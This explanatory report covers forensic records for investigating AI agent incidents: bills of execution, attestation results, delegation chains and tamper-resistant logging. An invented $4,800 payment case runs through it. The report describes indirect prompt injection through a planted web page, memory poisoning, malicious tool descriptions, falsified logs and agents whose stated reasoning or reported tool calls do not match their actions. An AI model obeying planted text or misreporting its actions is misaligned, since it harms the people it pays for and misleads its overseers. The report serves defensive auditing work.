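# Software bills of execution, attestation results and delegation chains as evidence after AI agent incidents

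## The questions an investigator must answer after an agent incident

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act on other systems as well as produce text. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and make purchases. When an agent causes harm, such as by paying the wrong supplier or deleting a database, an investigator has to work out what happened, and three kinds of record can help. A software bill of execution lists what an agent used and did in one run. An attestation result is a verifier's signed judgement of the machine and software that ran the agent. A delegation chain links the grants by which authority passed from a person to each agent involved. The software bill of execution is still a proposal with no agreed standard or schema, so anyone who wants one has to assemble it from similar published formats.

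### How an agent acts

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and the harness is the software that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines where the agent stores its state and when a run may stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop alone, and puts the prompts and tool descriptions under "scaffolding". The wider sense is more useful to an investigator because a change to any of these parts can change what the agent does.

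A model cannot open a file or send a payment by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the harness carries out the request. A logged tool call is therefore evidence of what the model requested, but not proof that the action was completed, because the harness may have refused the call or the tool may have failed halfway.

Agents can also invoke other agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) defines a sub-agent as an agent invoked by another agent rather than directly by a user. The term describes an agent's role in an interaction, so the same payment agent is a sub-agent when a purchasing agent invokes it but not when a clerk does.

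### A payment of $4,800

In an invented case, Priya, a purchasing clerk, tells purchasing agent A at 14:00 to reorder printer parts from approved suppliers. She sets a $500 limit, and her permission expires at 18:00. Agent A asks research agent B for quotes. B reads a web page in which somebody has planted an instruction aimed at AI agents, and B's report to A then lists an unapproved supplier as approved. A tells payment agent C to pay, and $4,800 leaves the company's account.

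An investigator who arrives the next morning doesn't know about the planted instruction, only that $4,800 went to a supplier nobody had approved. Several explanations fit. Somebody may have altered the software, perhaps by replacing the payment tool with a version that no longer checks the ceiling. Text planted on a web page may have steered the agents, passing from the page into B's input and from B's report into A's (an attack called indirect prompt injection). C may have held too much authority, such as a credential valid for any payment from the account, so that nothing enforced Priya's $500 ceiling at the point of payment. Or a model may have made an error, such as misreading the supplier list or turning a quote of $480.00 into $4,800.

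More than one of these explanations can be true. Planted text might explain the wrong supplier but not the amount of $4,800, which is more than nine times what Priya allowed.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. Its candidate causes are poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, prompt injection, a model update and a weak check on the transaction tool. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts about reporting agent incidents, would add a malicious sub-agent, faulty communication between agents and mistakes in deployment.

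How far anyone can narrow such a list depends on what evidence they can access. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial case, the firm has its logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model, while the model's provider can. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so its conclusions are less certain. Priya's employer would be in the same position as the firm unless it had trained the model itself.

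### Four questions and the records that bear on them

To choose among the explanations, the investigator has to establish what ran, in what state, on whose authority and with what effect.

| Question | Record that bears on it | What it could settle in Priya's case |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Software bill of execution | Which models, prompts, tools and web pages A, B and C used, and in what order |
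| In what state? | Attestation result | Whether the machines were running the software the company had approved |
| On whose authority? | Delegation chain | Whether the $500 ceiling, the supplier rule and the 18:00 expiry reached C |
| With what effect? | Software bill of execution, compared with the bank's own record | Whether a single payment went out, for how much and to whom |

The last row needs two sources because an agent can request a payment that is never made. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each service that receives an agent's request to keep its own record, based on the request as it arrived rather than the agent's report of it. In Priya's case that service is the bank. Their design has four record types, for conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Evidence about the machine's state is an optional attachment to any of them.

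Goli (2026) gives a different list in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*: who an agent is, what it is currently allowed to do, why a specific action was allowed, what the agent consumed before acting, and whether the company can stop it and reconstruct events. Three of the five questions concern identity and authority, but none concerns whether the software on the machine was the approved software. A company could therefore answer all five well and still be unable to rule out tampering with agent C.

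The four questions are mostly about what occurred, but an investigation eventually needs more than that. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for making groups of agents open to investigation, separates what occurred from what caused it and who is answerable, and holds that each needs its own standard of evidence. For example, finding the planted instruction in the text that B's model received would establish that the model was exposed to it, but not that B would have reported the supplier correctly without it.

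The records rely on older computer security tools, including the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, calls an SBOM a nested inventory. Each SBOM describes one version of the software. If the company ran the same version of agent C on Monday without trouble and on Tuesday with a loss of $4,800, both runs would have the same SBOM, which is why investigators would want a separate bill of execution.

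A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a hash function, and it changes if the hashed data change. Anyone who kept the digest of the approved payment tool can compare it with the digest of the file on C's machine. CISA's 2026 edition makes a digest of each component one of the minimum elements.

A digital signature ties data to a secret key. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a proper signature lets others verify where the data came from and that nobody has changed them, and makes it hard for the signer to disown them. Chain of custody is a practice older than computers. NIST's *chain of custody* entry defines it as the documentation of each person who handled a piece of evidence, with the date, time and purpose of every transfer.

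### Why ordinary logs often fail

Priya's employer would probably start with the harness's log. Suppose it has one line for the payment, with the time, the names of agent C and the tool, and the word "success".

Several parties could have changed that line. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, whereas operating systems have ways to protect their logs, such as files that accept new entries but no changes to old ones. The company that operates the agents can usually edit the file too, which matters in a dispute with an insurer or supplier. Sardianos and colleagues point out that the suspects produce the record. Whoever controls the logging can omit, reorder or make up entries. The usual protection against tampering shows that nobody altered the existing entries, but it cannot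 show that none are missing.

Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, points out that a signature on a log record identifies the key that signed it but not the state of the machine that used the key. An operator can swap the model for a cheaper one, or disable a safety filter, and still produce a well-formed, correctly signed log that is wrong. Remote attestation, in which a machine sends signed measurements of its own software to a verifier, addresses that gap. The log's value as evidence also depends on who keeps it. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry, but a third party would not treat such a record by itself as binding on anyone.

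The log line also does not show who or what authorized the payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz give almost the same example, an entry that reads "payment executed" with no link to the user's intent, an approval or any step of delegation. Common logging conventions do little to prevent this omission. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which standardize the fields in such logs, list tool-call fields for the tool's name, type, description, arguments and result, among others, but none for the person or permission behind the call.

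Goli notes that shared accounts make attribution even harder. If A, B and C all reach the payment system through one service account, the bank sees a single customer. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude works under the organization's shared identity in team channels, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who gave the instruction. The same documentation shows that logs can record the call structure fairly well. When one agent starts another, the sub-agent's calls nest under the parent's tool call, so an investigator could see that A had invoked C, but not whether A passed on the $500 ceiling. For that, Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to include the identity used for each tool call, and whether the agent was acting with a user's permissions or its own.

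The third weakness is that many logs omit what the model saw, and this is the weakness that most hinders testing the theory of planted text. By default, OpenTelemetry records no instructions, inputs or outputs because they are often large and sensitive. Claude Code's traces are off until an administrator enables them, and they still redact the user's prompt, the details of tool inputs and the content of tools until someone changes three more settings. Even then, Claude Code cuts content off at 60 KB by default, and it keeps no copy of a web page if the fetch moved to the background while running. Events exported from Cowork, another Anthropic agent, hold only metadata until the customer opts in.

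With settings like these, the employer could learn that B fetched a page and how much text the model processed, but not that the page contained an instruction. The page may have changed by morning, and there is usually no copy elsewhere. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the assembled input to the model among the evidence that exists only briefly and that systems rarely keep, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated input may not outlast the incident.

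A model's explanation, given afterwards, of why it acted is weak evidence. Sardianos and colleagues treat such an account as one more thing to explain, because the reasons a model gives do not reliably match what determined its behaviour.

More logging would help, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. But a full record of Priya's run might contain supplier prices and bank details, and European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data to a minimum. For live systems, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log.

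The law does not yet specify how much evidence is enough. The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but the EU has deferred those duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the provisions prescribe no log fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory, and that six months may pass before anyone notices an attacker's gradual compromise.

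### The standing of the published formats

Many of the formats that could fill these gaps are Internet-Drafts, working documents circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page explains that anyone can write a draft, that the opinions in it are the authors' alone, and that it has no formal status. A draft submitted by an individual is therefore not a standard, and it does not necessarily have any standing in the IETF unless, for instance, a working group adopts it or the IETF approves it for the RFC series of finished documents.

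The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual draft that expires on 11 March 2027, and they describe the field names in their examples as placeholders. Sokolov also marks his draft, on combining records of agents' actions with attestation, as an individual submission that no working group has adopted.

Other pieces are more settled, including the general architecture for remote attestation, which is an RFC, and the two widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which have gone through international standards bodies. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems are only partly settled, since software already uses them but their official status is still "Development".

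The drafts are still useful because they contain some of the most specific thinking available on what to record. A company can adopt a draft format today, but it should note which version it used and keep a copy. A draft expires after six months at most, the next version may rename or drop fields, and an investigator may be reading the records years later.

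## What a software bill of execution should contain

The phrase "software bill of execution" has no settled definition. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of how hardware can protect AI agents and the data they handle, does not use the phrase but describes the gap that such a record would fill. A company in a regulated industry may have to show which model, software, tool policy and hardware processed its regulated data, and neither the research reviewed in the survey nor regulatory guidance specifies a standard set of evidence for this.

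A workable definition of a software bill of execution is a record of one run of one agent that lists the components the agent used, the inputs it received, the decisions that allowed or blocked its actions, the tool calls it made and the effects of those calls. A run begins when the harness starts the agent on a task and ends when the harness stops it. Priya's order for printer parts would therefore produce three bills, one each for agents A, B and C. The bills for B and C would need a pointer back to A's.

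### What existing inventories list

Software companies keep several kinds of inventory, and a bill of execution can use elements of each. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026), most cybersecurity programs start by identifying components.

| Inventory | What it lists | What it would show about agent B |
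|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Libraries, packages and modules, with their versions, licences and sources | The harness and its libraries |
| AI bill of materials | Datasets and their origins; the model's identity, architecture, hyperparameters and licence; AI libraries; digests | The model behind B and, if the provider discloses it, the training data |
| Agent bill of materials (AgBOM) | Packages, models, capabilities, knowledge sources, memory and tools | B's page-fetching tool, but not the page |
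| Agentic AI bill of materials (agentic AIBOM) | The contents of an SBOM, plus the state of the running environment, the times at which dependencies loaded, and the reasons for vulnerability findings | Whether B's libraries changed during the run |

Ngo, of Microsoft, whose list the second row follows, argues that an AI bill of materials can serve as a forensic record in incident response. It can for some incidents, since a digest of the model's weights would expose an altered file. The digest would not expose the attack in which B read the planted page, because nobody altered a file. VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility* makes the general point that these inventories do not block prompt injection, because the attack exploits what a model does, not where it came from.

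The AgBOM comes closest to a record of a run. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, a proposal from a nonprofit that writes software security guidance, extends existing SBOM formats. The CycloneDX version is a working draft, and OWASP is still asking for help with the SPDX version. For each model, OWASP wants the name, version, endpoint, context window and arguments, among other details. It also wants the inventory updated during a run whenever a tool, model, memory store, knowledge source, tool server or other agent appears, disappears or changes its capabilities. An investigator could use a series of timestamped AgBOMs to find out what B was able to use at 14:03, but not what B used. OWASP's parameters for a tool don't include a digest, so two versions of a payment tool with the same name, description and endpoint would look identical.

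The word "agentic" in the table's last row is a little misleading. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) designed three software modules that keep an inventory current. One reconstructs the baseline environment, one monitors changes while the software runs, and one assesses whether a known vulnerability is exploitable under those conditions. The modules follow set policies and do not learn, so the inventory's "decision provenance" explains why a module gave a vulnerability a certain rating, not why a language model fetched a page or made a payment. The modules are meant to save work, because the paper cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in an SBOM's components are not exploitable in the finished product.

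*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* presents a similar framework and measures the benefit of runtime data. In controlled experiments, the framework cut false positives by up to 42% compared with matching a static SBOM against a list of known vulnerabilities. It scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false positives and missed cases. The gain is substantial, but it was measured on sorting vulnerabilities, which is a different task from reconstructing what an agent did.

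*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) released a reference schema for a format called ABOM, with 12 tests and a validator that checks whether a file follows the schema. It also recommends a schema for action logs to designers and regulators. It makes sense to keep an inventory separate from a log of actions, and a bill of execution needs to draw on both.

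*Proof of Execution* (2026) explains which questions an inventory doesn't answer. Supply-chain attestations record how software was built, but the compliance questions about an agent concern its whole path through a task: whether each step was authorized, whether the lasting changes match permitted actions, and whether anyone can reconstruct the path afterwards.

### The fields of the record

For each field, the company has to decide whether to keep the full content or only a digest. An investigator can use a digest to check that a copy matches the original, but not to recreate the original. The company should therefore keep the full content of anything that nobody else is sure to preserve, such as the web page B read. A digest is enough for the payment tool's code if the company's code repository will still hold that version when an investigator asks for it.

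Digests are also a poor way to hide short values. Anyone who sees a digest of "$4,800" can hash every plausible amount until one matches. Sensitive values should be stored separately, with a pointer in the record, as OpenTelemetry suggests for prompts.

| Field | Question it answers | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which entries belong to this run, and what started it? | Full value |
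| Model version and sampling settings | Which model produced the output, and how much randomness did the settings allow? | Full values, plus a digest of the weights if the company holds them |
| System prompt | What standing instructions did the model have? | Full text |
| Tool definitions and servers as loaded | What could the agent do, and what did the model read about each tool? | Full definitions; a digest of the tool's code |
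| Input at each step | What did the model have to go on when it chose an action? | Full text, with one copy of each repeated piece |
| Memory reads and writes | Did an earlier run affect this one, and could this one affect a later run? | Full text of each item, and the run that wrote it |
| Retrieved text with its source | What outside text reached the agent, and from where? | Full copy, address and time |
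| Tool arguments and results | What did the model request, and what came back? | Full content; a digest for large files with a lasting copy elsewhere |
| Policy decisions and approvals | Which rule or person allowed the action? | Full decision, with a digest of the exact action |
| Effects confirmed by the target system | What changed outside the agent? | The target's full confirmation |
| Attestation result and delegation grant in force | What machine state and what authority applied at this step? | Identifier and digest of each, with the originals in separate storage |

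The run identifier links all the other entries. Without A's identifier in B's record, an investigator would have to match the two records by time, which becomes guesswork if A had several research agents working at once. Recording what triggered the run also helps. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Agent Execution Record. Its example record, for a database failure, opens with the support ticket that started the investigation, its severity, and the on-call team that delegated the work. For A, the trigger would be Priya's message at 14:00.

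The record should give the model's dated version, because a provider may change the model behind a name while keeping the name. It should also include the sampling settings, which control how the harness or provider picks each next word from the model's list of likely ones. The best-known setting is temperature, and raising it makes the choice more random. Rerunning a step requires these settings, although even identical settings may not reproduce the same words.

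The Agent Execution Record's sample identifies the prompt by a version label, "rca-prompt-v7.2". The label is useful only if someone keeps version 7.2 and it is never edited in place. A system prompt is usually short compared with the rest of the run, so storing its text takes little space.

The bill should also include the full text of tool definitions, because the model reads them. Chu describes malicious tool servers that hide instructions in a tool's description. These instructions can affect the model in the same way as the text on B's planted page, and an investigator could not find them from the tool's name alone. A digest of the code shows only whether somebody replaced the tool.

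The input at each step takes up the most space, since a harness typically resends most of the conversation each time it calls the model. A run of 40 steps could contain 40 copies of the same system prompt. The harness can avoid this by storing each piece of text once under its digest and listing the digests, in order, for every step. Each step's list must omit any text the harness cut from the input. Otherwise, if the harness dropped the approved supplier list to fit the model's length limit, the investigator would wrongly assume that B's model had it.

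An agent's memory can carry the effects of one run into a later one. In one of Chu's examples, an agent retrieves a malicious document during a routine search, the document corrupts the agent's long-term memory, and the corrupted entry influences an unrelated session weeks later. Chu also reports that MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries, injected false memories with 98.2% success. The record therefore needs to identify the run that wrote each memory the agent reads. If the memory store overwrites old values, the harness should save them first.

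The harness should keep each retrieved page both as it arrived and as the model received it. Fetching tools often convert a page to plain text. White text on a white background is invisible in a browser but may remain in the plain-text version.

The record should link each sensitive tool argument to the step that supplied it, wherever the harness can trace it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording agent runs, gives the example of a log in which an agent retrieves a web page and later sends an email. The log may not show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user's instruction or the model. The account number in C's payment could likewise have come from the company's supplier list or from B's report.

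Each policy decision should refer to one exact action. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent must collect signed approvals from a test system, a code-review system and a security scanner before it can release new software. Each approval includes the intended action's identifier and an expiry time, and the system rejects the request if an approval is missing, expired or tied to a different action. If the identifier covers the amount and the payee, an approval for $480.00 could not authorize a payment of $4,800. The record must also capture decisions as they happen. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an earlier draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, treats authorization as changing over time, because agents, sub-agents and people can all alter it during a run. A copy of C's permissions from the next morning might not match those at the time of payment.

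Confirmation of an action's effects must come from outside the company. For requests between two organizations' agents, *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) proposes that the requesting organization sign the terms of each action and that the performing organization check them against its own rules. Priya's employer could start more simply by recording the bank's transaction number, amount, payee and time. If no confirmation arrives, the harness should write "unconfirmed", because an empty field could equally mean that nobody asked for confirmation.

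The last row of the table connects the bill of execution to the other two records. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that a credential records who received which permission at the time of issue, and need not show what software later produced a given output. An investigator could have a valid grant for B and a clean attestation result for B's machine even if neither applied at 14:03. Including the digests of both in every step lets the investigator check whether they applied.

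### The draft format for agent conversations

In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) draft a format that covers much of this list. They compared eleven legal and industry frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the payment card industry's security standard, and sorted the logging requirements into eleven categories. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum. The card industry's guidance is particularly relevant to a payment agent because it says companies should log enough, where possible, to audit both the prompts and the model's reasoning.

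A record in this format has a version, an identifier and a session. The session identifies the model and its provider, then lists entries in order. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, reasoning or a system event, such as a change of permission. Entries can refer to a parent entry, and a shared identifier can link a tool call to its result. The record also has a place for the name of the program that made it, since that program translates the agent's native log and could introduce errors. A signed envelope encloses the whole record.

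The draft makes few of these details compulsory. Timestamps on entries are optional, and so is the identifier that links a call to its result. A session with no entries would satisfy the schema. A company that adopts the format should set stricter rules for itself, or its records may be valid but of little use.

The envelope's signature covers the record and one header. A second header, which the signature does not cover, holds a summary with the session identifier, the agent's vendor, the start time and a digest of the record. Somebody could change the start time in that summary without invalidating the signature, so investigators should read times from the signed record and treat the summary only as a label.

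*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, has no named place for several fields in the table above, including sampling settings, policy decisions, the delegation grant and the attestation result. Implementers can add their own fields to most parts of the record, so all of these can be included, but two companies could easily store the same fact under different names. A separate draft submitted to the IETF, which defines a format called AgentInteractionRecord, adds the requirement that a reader be able to detect omissions. The version of *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* described here expired on 29 August 2026, and a later revision exists.

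### A sample step from agent B's run

Suppose the planted page belongs to an invented supplier, Northgate Parts. B's bill of execution might describe the step that fetched the page as follows, with digests shortened.

```json
{
  "run": "B-0417",
  "started_by_run": "A-0416",
  "step": 3,
  "time": "14:03:20",
  "model": {
    "version": "example-model-2026-10-01",
    "version_source": "stated by provider",
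    "temperature": 0.2
  },
  "system_prompt": "sha256:91c4...",
  "tools_loaded": "sha256:07be...",
  "model_input": ["sha256:91c4...", "sha256:07be...", "sha256:5d20..."],
  "memory_reads": [],
  "memory_writes": [],
  "tool_call": {
    "id": "call-3",
    "name": "fetch_page",
    "arguments": { "page": "Northgate Parts price list" }
  },
  "policy_decision": { "rule": "web-read-v2", "outcome": "allowed" },
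  "tool_result": {
    "call": "call-3",
    "page_as_received": "sha256:e8a7...",
    "text_extracted": "sha256:3f19..."
  },
  "full_copies": "evidence store, item 118",
  "confirmed_effect": "none expected",
  "attestation_result": "sha256:b6d2...",
  "delegation_grant": "sha256:c055..."
}
```

The investigator opens item 118, hashes the two saved versions of the page and finds that the digests match the record. The extracted text contains a sentence telling AI agents to list Northgate Parts as an approved supplier. The investigator next checks whether the model received that sentence. If the digest beginning 3f19 also appears in the list of model inputs for step 4, where B wrote its report, the harness included the text in the model's input.

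The empty memory lists are included to show that B read and wrote no memories at this step. If the fields were missing, an investigator might not know whether the harness recorded memory at all.

### Influence and support

Even if step 4 confirms that the model received the page, it doesn't show how the page affected B's report. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and describe a run as a graph in which typed links connect texts and steps. Two of their nine link types are especially useful for describing what is still missing. A step depends on a text if the step would have gone differently without it, and a text supports a claim if its content gives good grounds for the claim.

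Whether a text influenced a report is a separate question from whether it supports the report. The planted page may well have influenced B's report, but it does not support the statement that Northgate Parts is approved, because a supplier cannot approve itself on the company's behalf. If B's input also included the company's real supplier list, that list contradicts the report even if it had no influence on it. An investigator who uses one word, such as "source", for both relations could mistake the page B cited for a reason to believe B, or assume that B relied on the list because it was in B's input.

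Wang and colleagues also distinguish links by their source. The harness can log some directly, such as the link between a tool call and its result. People or models infer others after the run. An agent may also declare a link, for example by citing a page, and these declarations are the weakest evidence because the cited page may not say what the agent claims.

The kind of dependence at issue with the planted page is always inferred. Establishing it requires rerunning the step without the page or tracking how information flowed through the system. Support requires a reader's judgement. More detailed logging would therefore establish neither dependence nor support, and Wang and colleagues advise keeping logs at the level of steps and spending the money on careful annotation and the ability to replay runs. In a bill of execution, the harness should therefore record only the links it observes.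 Investigators can add inferred links later in a separate file, along with their own names and methods, so that nobody confuses a finding with a log entry.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues saw little reporting of tamper-evident or attested records, and the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they compared mention no signing, tamper-evidence or attestation. Some of those systems may have undescribed protections. The 71 works surveyed are also a curated set that grew from 15 starting points, and 17 are unrefereed preprints, many of them on monitoring and security. Still, anyone who builds a bill of execution on existing research tools should expect to add tamper protection themselves.

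### Hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own machines can hash the weights file and put the digest in the record. It should do the same for any adapters, the small add-on weight files that adjust a model's behaviour. Most companies send their requests to a provider and can't hash the weights because they don't have them.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes an operator that tells a regulator it runs a particular, audited version of a model, and produces signed records of each action with the inputs, tool calls, outcome and authorizing person. The software whose integrity is in doubt generates every field in those records, so a reviewer cannot tell from a valid signature which model was running.

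With a hosted model, the customer can record only the version string that the provider reported. The record should label that string as such, as the sample does with "stated by provider". It should also keep any request identifier the provider returned, so that an investigator can ask for the provider's own log of the same call. If the provider offers attestation, the customer could use it to check the reported version.

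A digest of the weights does not show whether somebody corrupted them during training. Forough and colleagues note that a model with weights poisoned in this way will pass attestation and then run exactly as measured. The digest would show that B used the same weights on Monday and Tuesday, but the weights could have been bad on both days.

### Tools that appear mid-run

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server sends the agent a list of the tools it offers. The server can add a tool or rewrite a tool's description during a run. A list recorded at the start would then omit the new tool, and a list recorded at the end could include a tool that did not exist when the agent made its decision.

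OWASP's update triggers suggest recording each change as an event. When a tool first appears or changes, the harness saves its full definition, the server's identity, the time and the step number. Every later step refers to the current set of definitions by its digest, as "tools_loaded" does in the sample. If a server changed the description of C's payment tool at 14:05 and C paid at 14:07, the investigator could recover the exact wording that C's model received.

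The event should include who or what accepted the new tool. An agent that can connect to any server it finds in effect accepts everything, and the record should make that policy explicit by including the rule that allowed the connection.

### Reasoning that may not explain the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators are probably more likely to read too much into this text than into any other part of the record. If B's reasoning included "Northgate Parts appears on the approved list", that alone would not show that B had misread the list. Reasoning written before an action has the same weakness as an explanation given afterwards. According to Wang and colleagues, a model may cite a passage that it did not use, or act on a memory that it never mentions. They would class any link drawn from such text as declared, and want a replay or an annotator to validate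 it. Birkholz and colleagues also want their format to help detect agents whose visible reasoning differs from the reasoning that actually produced their actions.

Some providers encrypt the reasoning, so the harness has no readable text to record. In that case, the draft format stores the encrypted text in its own field and leaves the field for the readable version empty. The harness should keep the encrypted text because the provider may later be able to decrypt it for an investigator.

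Recorded reasoning is still worth keeping in full because many of its statements are about actions, which an investigator can check. The Agent Execution Record applies this idea to everything an agent reports about itself. The agent writes its own account of its plans and steps, while three separate programs capture its tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. After the session, another program compares the agent's account with the captured data and scores how closely they agree. If B stated in its reasoning that it had checked the approved supplier list, but the captured tool calls contained no such lookup, the investigator would know that the statement was false without having to determine what led to the report.

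## Capturing events where the agent cannot alter them

A bill of execution is only as reliable as the program that writes it, which is usually the harness. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark of whether outsiders can check the records of agent runs, found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all sixteen agent frameworks it examined. Readers of such records, both people and models, could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but the best reader noticed only half of the deliberate alterations to the records. An investigator of Priya's $4,800 payment would therefore want at least one record that the harness did not write.

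### Six places to record

The table lists several points where a company can record an agent's actions, in order of distance from the agent. A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that can allow, block and record each call. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs need it to start other programs, open files or use the network.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
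|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Stated plans, reasons and results | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong | The model, or anyone whose text steers it |
| Harness | The model's input and output, tool calls and results | Effects inside a tool or a remote service | Whoever runs the harness or breaks into it |
| Gateway | Each request, the decision on it and the tool's reply | Calls that take another route; what the model read beforehand | Whoever runs the gateway |
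| Operating system kernel | Programs started, files opened, network connections | Which agent was responsible; anything on another machine | An administrator of the machine |
| Model provider | The input as received and the model that answered | Whether the harness carried out the tool call | The provider |
| System acted upon | The request as it arrived and the resulting change | The agent's reasons; requests that never arrived | Whoever runs that system |

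Records made further from the agent are harder for its operator to falsify, but they usually capture less about why the agent acted. The bank can show that $4,800 left the account, but only the harness can save the page that B read, so an investigator needs records from both.

Recording events outside the model helps, even when the software that runs the agent does the recording. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), that software issues a signed receipt for each tool call. As with the Agent Execution Record, a checker compares the receipts with the model's account and finds calls that the model invented or left out. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that the same software holds the signing key, so the receipts do not protect against a dishonest operator.

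Recording in the kernel doesn't require the agent's cooperation. *AgentSight* (2025) does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. The tool intercepts encrypted traffic between the agent and the model and records the requests that programs make to the kernel. An administrator could still disable it, and it cannot record what happens inside the bank.

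The provider can record some facts that nobody else can. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes a receipt for each request that would record whether the requested model answered, whether the service switched to a fallback, and whether it truncated the input. The harness's list of inputs would not show truncation by the provider.

### Joining records from different places

The investigator has to work out which entries in these records concern the same payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose attaching an "audit context" to each request. It contains one identifier for the whole workflow and another for the event that led to the request, and it names the acting agent, the person that agent acts for and the parties involved so far. The context can travel in an access token or in the headers of a web request. An auditor later uses the identifiers to match the parties' separate records,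 so no central system has to monitor everything.

Suppose the harness gives Priya's message the identifier T-88. Agent A passes T-88 to B and C, and C sends it to the bank with the payment. The next morning, the investigator asks the bank for every record marked T-88. The bank's record lists C's tool call as the preceding event, C's record lists A's request, and A's record lists Priya's message.

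The bank copies the identifier from C's request, so a compromised C could send a payment under another workflow's identifier. The investigator should therefore also ask for every payment made with C's credential, whatever its identifier.

Outsiders can also learn from the context how large a workflow is and who took part in it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of parties with an opaque identifier when a request leaves the company. The employer would then have to keep a record of which parties each identifier stands for, or nobody could interpret the bank's record later. Their draft also lets two agents exchange copies of their records over the connection they already use. This is convenient, but each agent's operator then runs that agent's store.

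A tool call should produce two events with the same call identifier, one when it starts and one when it finishes. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 coding-agent sessions from one author's workstation. Of 3,548 requested file edits, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would have shown all 40 as done. Their prototype marks each request as proposed, then changes the mark to acknowledged, rejected or timed out. A payment marked as timed out may still have gone through, because the bank could have paid before the connection failed.

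Clocks on different machines often disagree. Suppose C sends its request at 14:07:10, but the bank's clock is slow and reads 14:07:07 when the request arrives. Sorted by time, the records would show the bank paying before C asked. The identifiers of preceding events correct the order by linking the payment to the request that caused it.

Khan and Kumar also specify hybrid logical clocks, which build the causal order into the timestamps. Every message carries its sender's timestamp. If that timestamp is ahead of the receiver's clock, the receiver adopts it and adds one to a counter. The bank would stamp its record 14:07:10 with a counter of 1, so the record would sort after C's request. Their prototype does not have these clocks yet. It uses ordinary time plus each record's position in its source file. Neither method can order two events if no chain of messages connects them. For example,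 if two research agents worked separately, their records may not show which read a page first.

### Matching agents to operating-system processes

A kernel record might show that process 4182, a running copy of a program, connected to the bank at 14:07:10. It would not show which agent was behind the connection, because the kernel does not track agents. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) built a system that cautiously links processes to agents.

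ExecWeave keeps the agent's reports and the operating system's observations in separate files. When a tool call contains a command, ExecWeave searches for a process with a matching program name or command line that starts within the next three seconds. It stops searching earlier if the tool call finishes or another command begins. If exactly one process matches, ExecWeave links it to the tool call and labels the link as inferred and non-causal. Otherwise, it makes no link.

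Suppose A had started two research agents, and both ran the same download program within a second of each other. ExecWeave would find two candidate processes for B's command and select neither. Picking the process closest in time would always give an answer, but it produced false links in Wong and Chen's tests.

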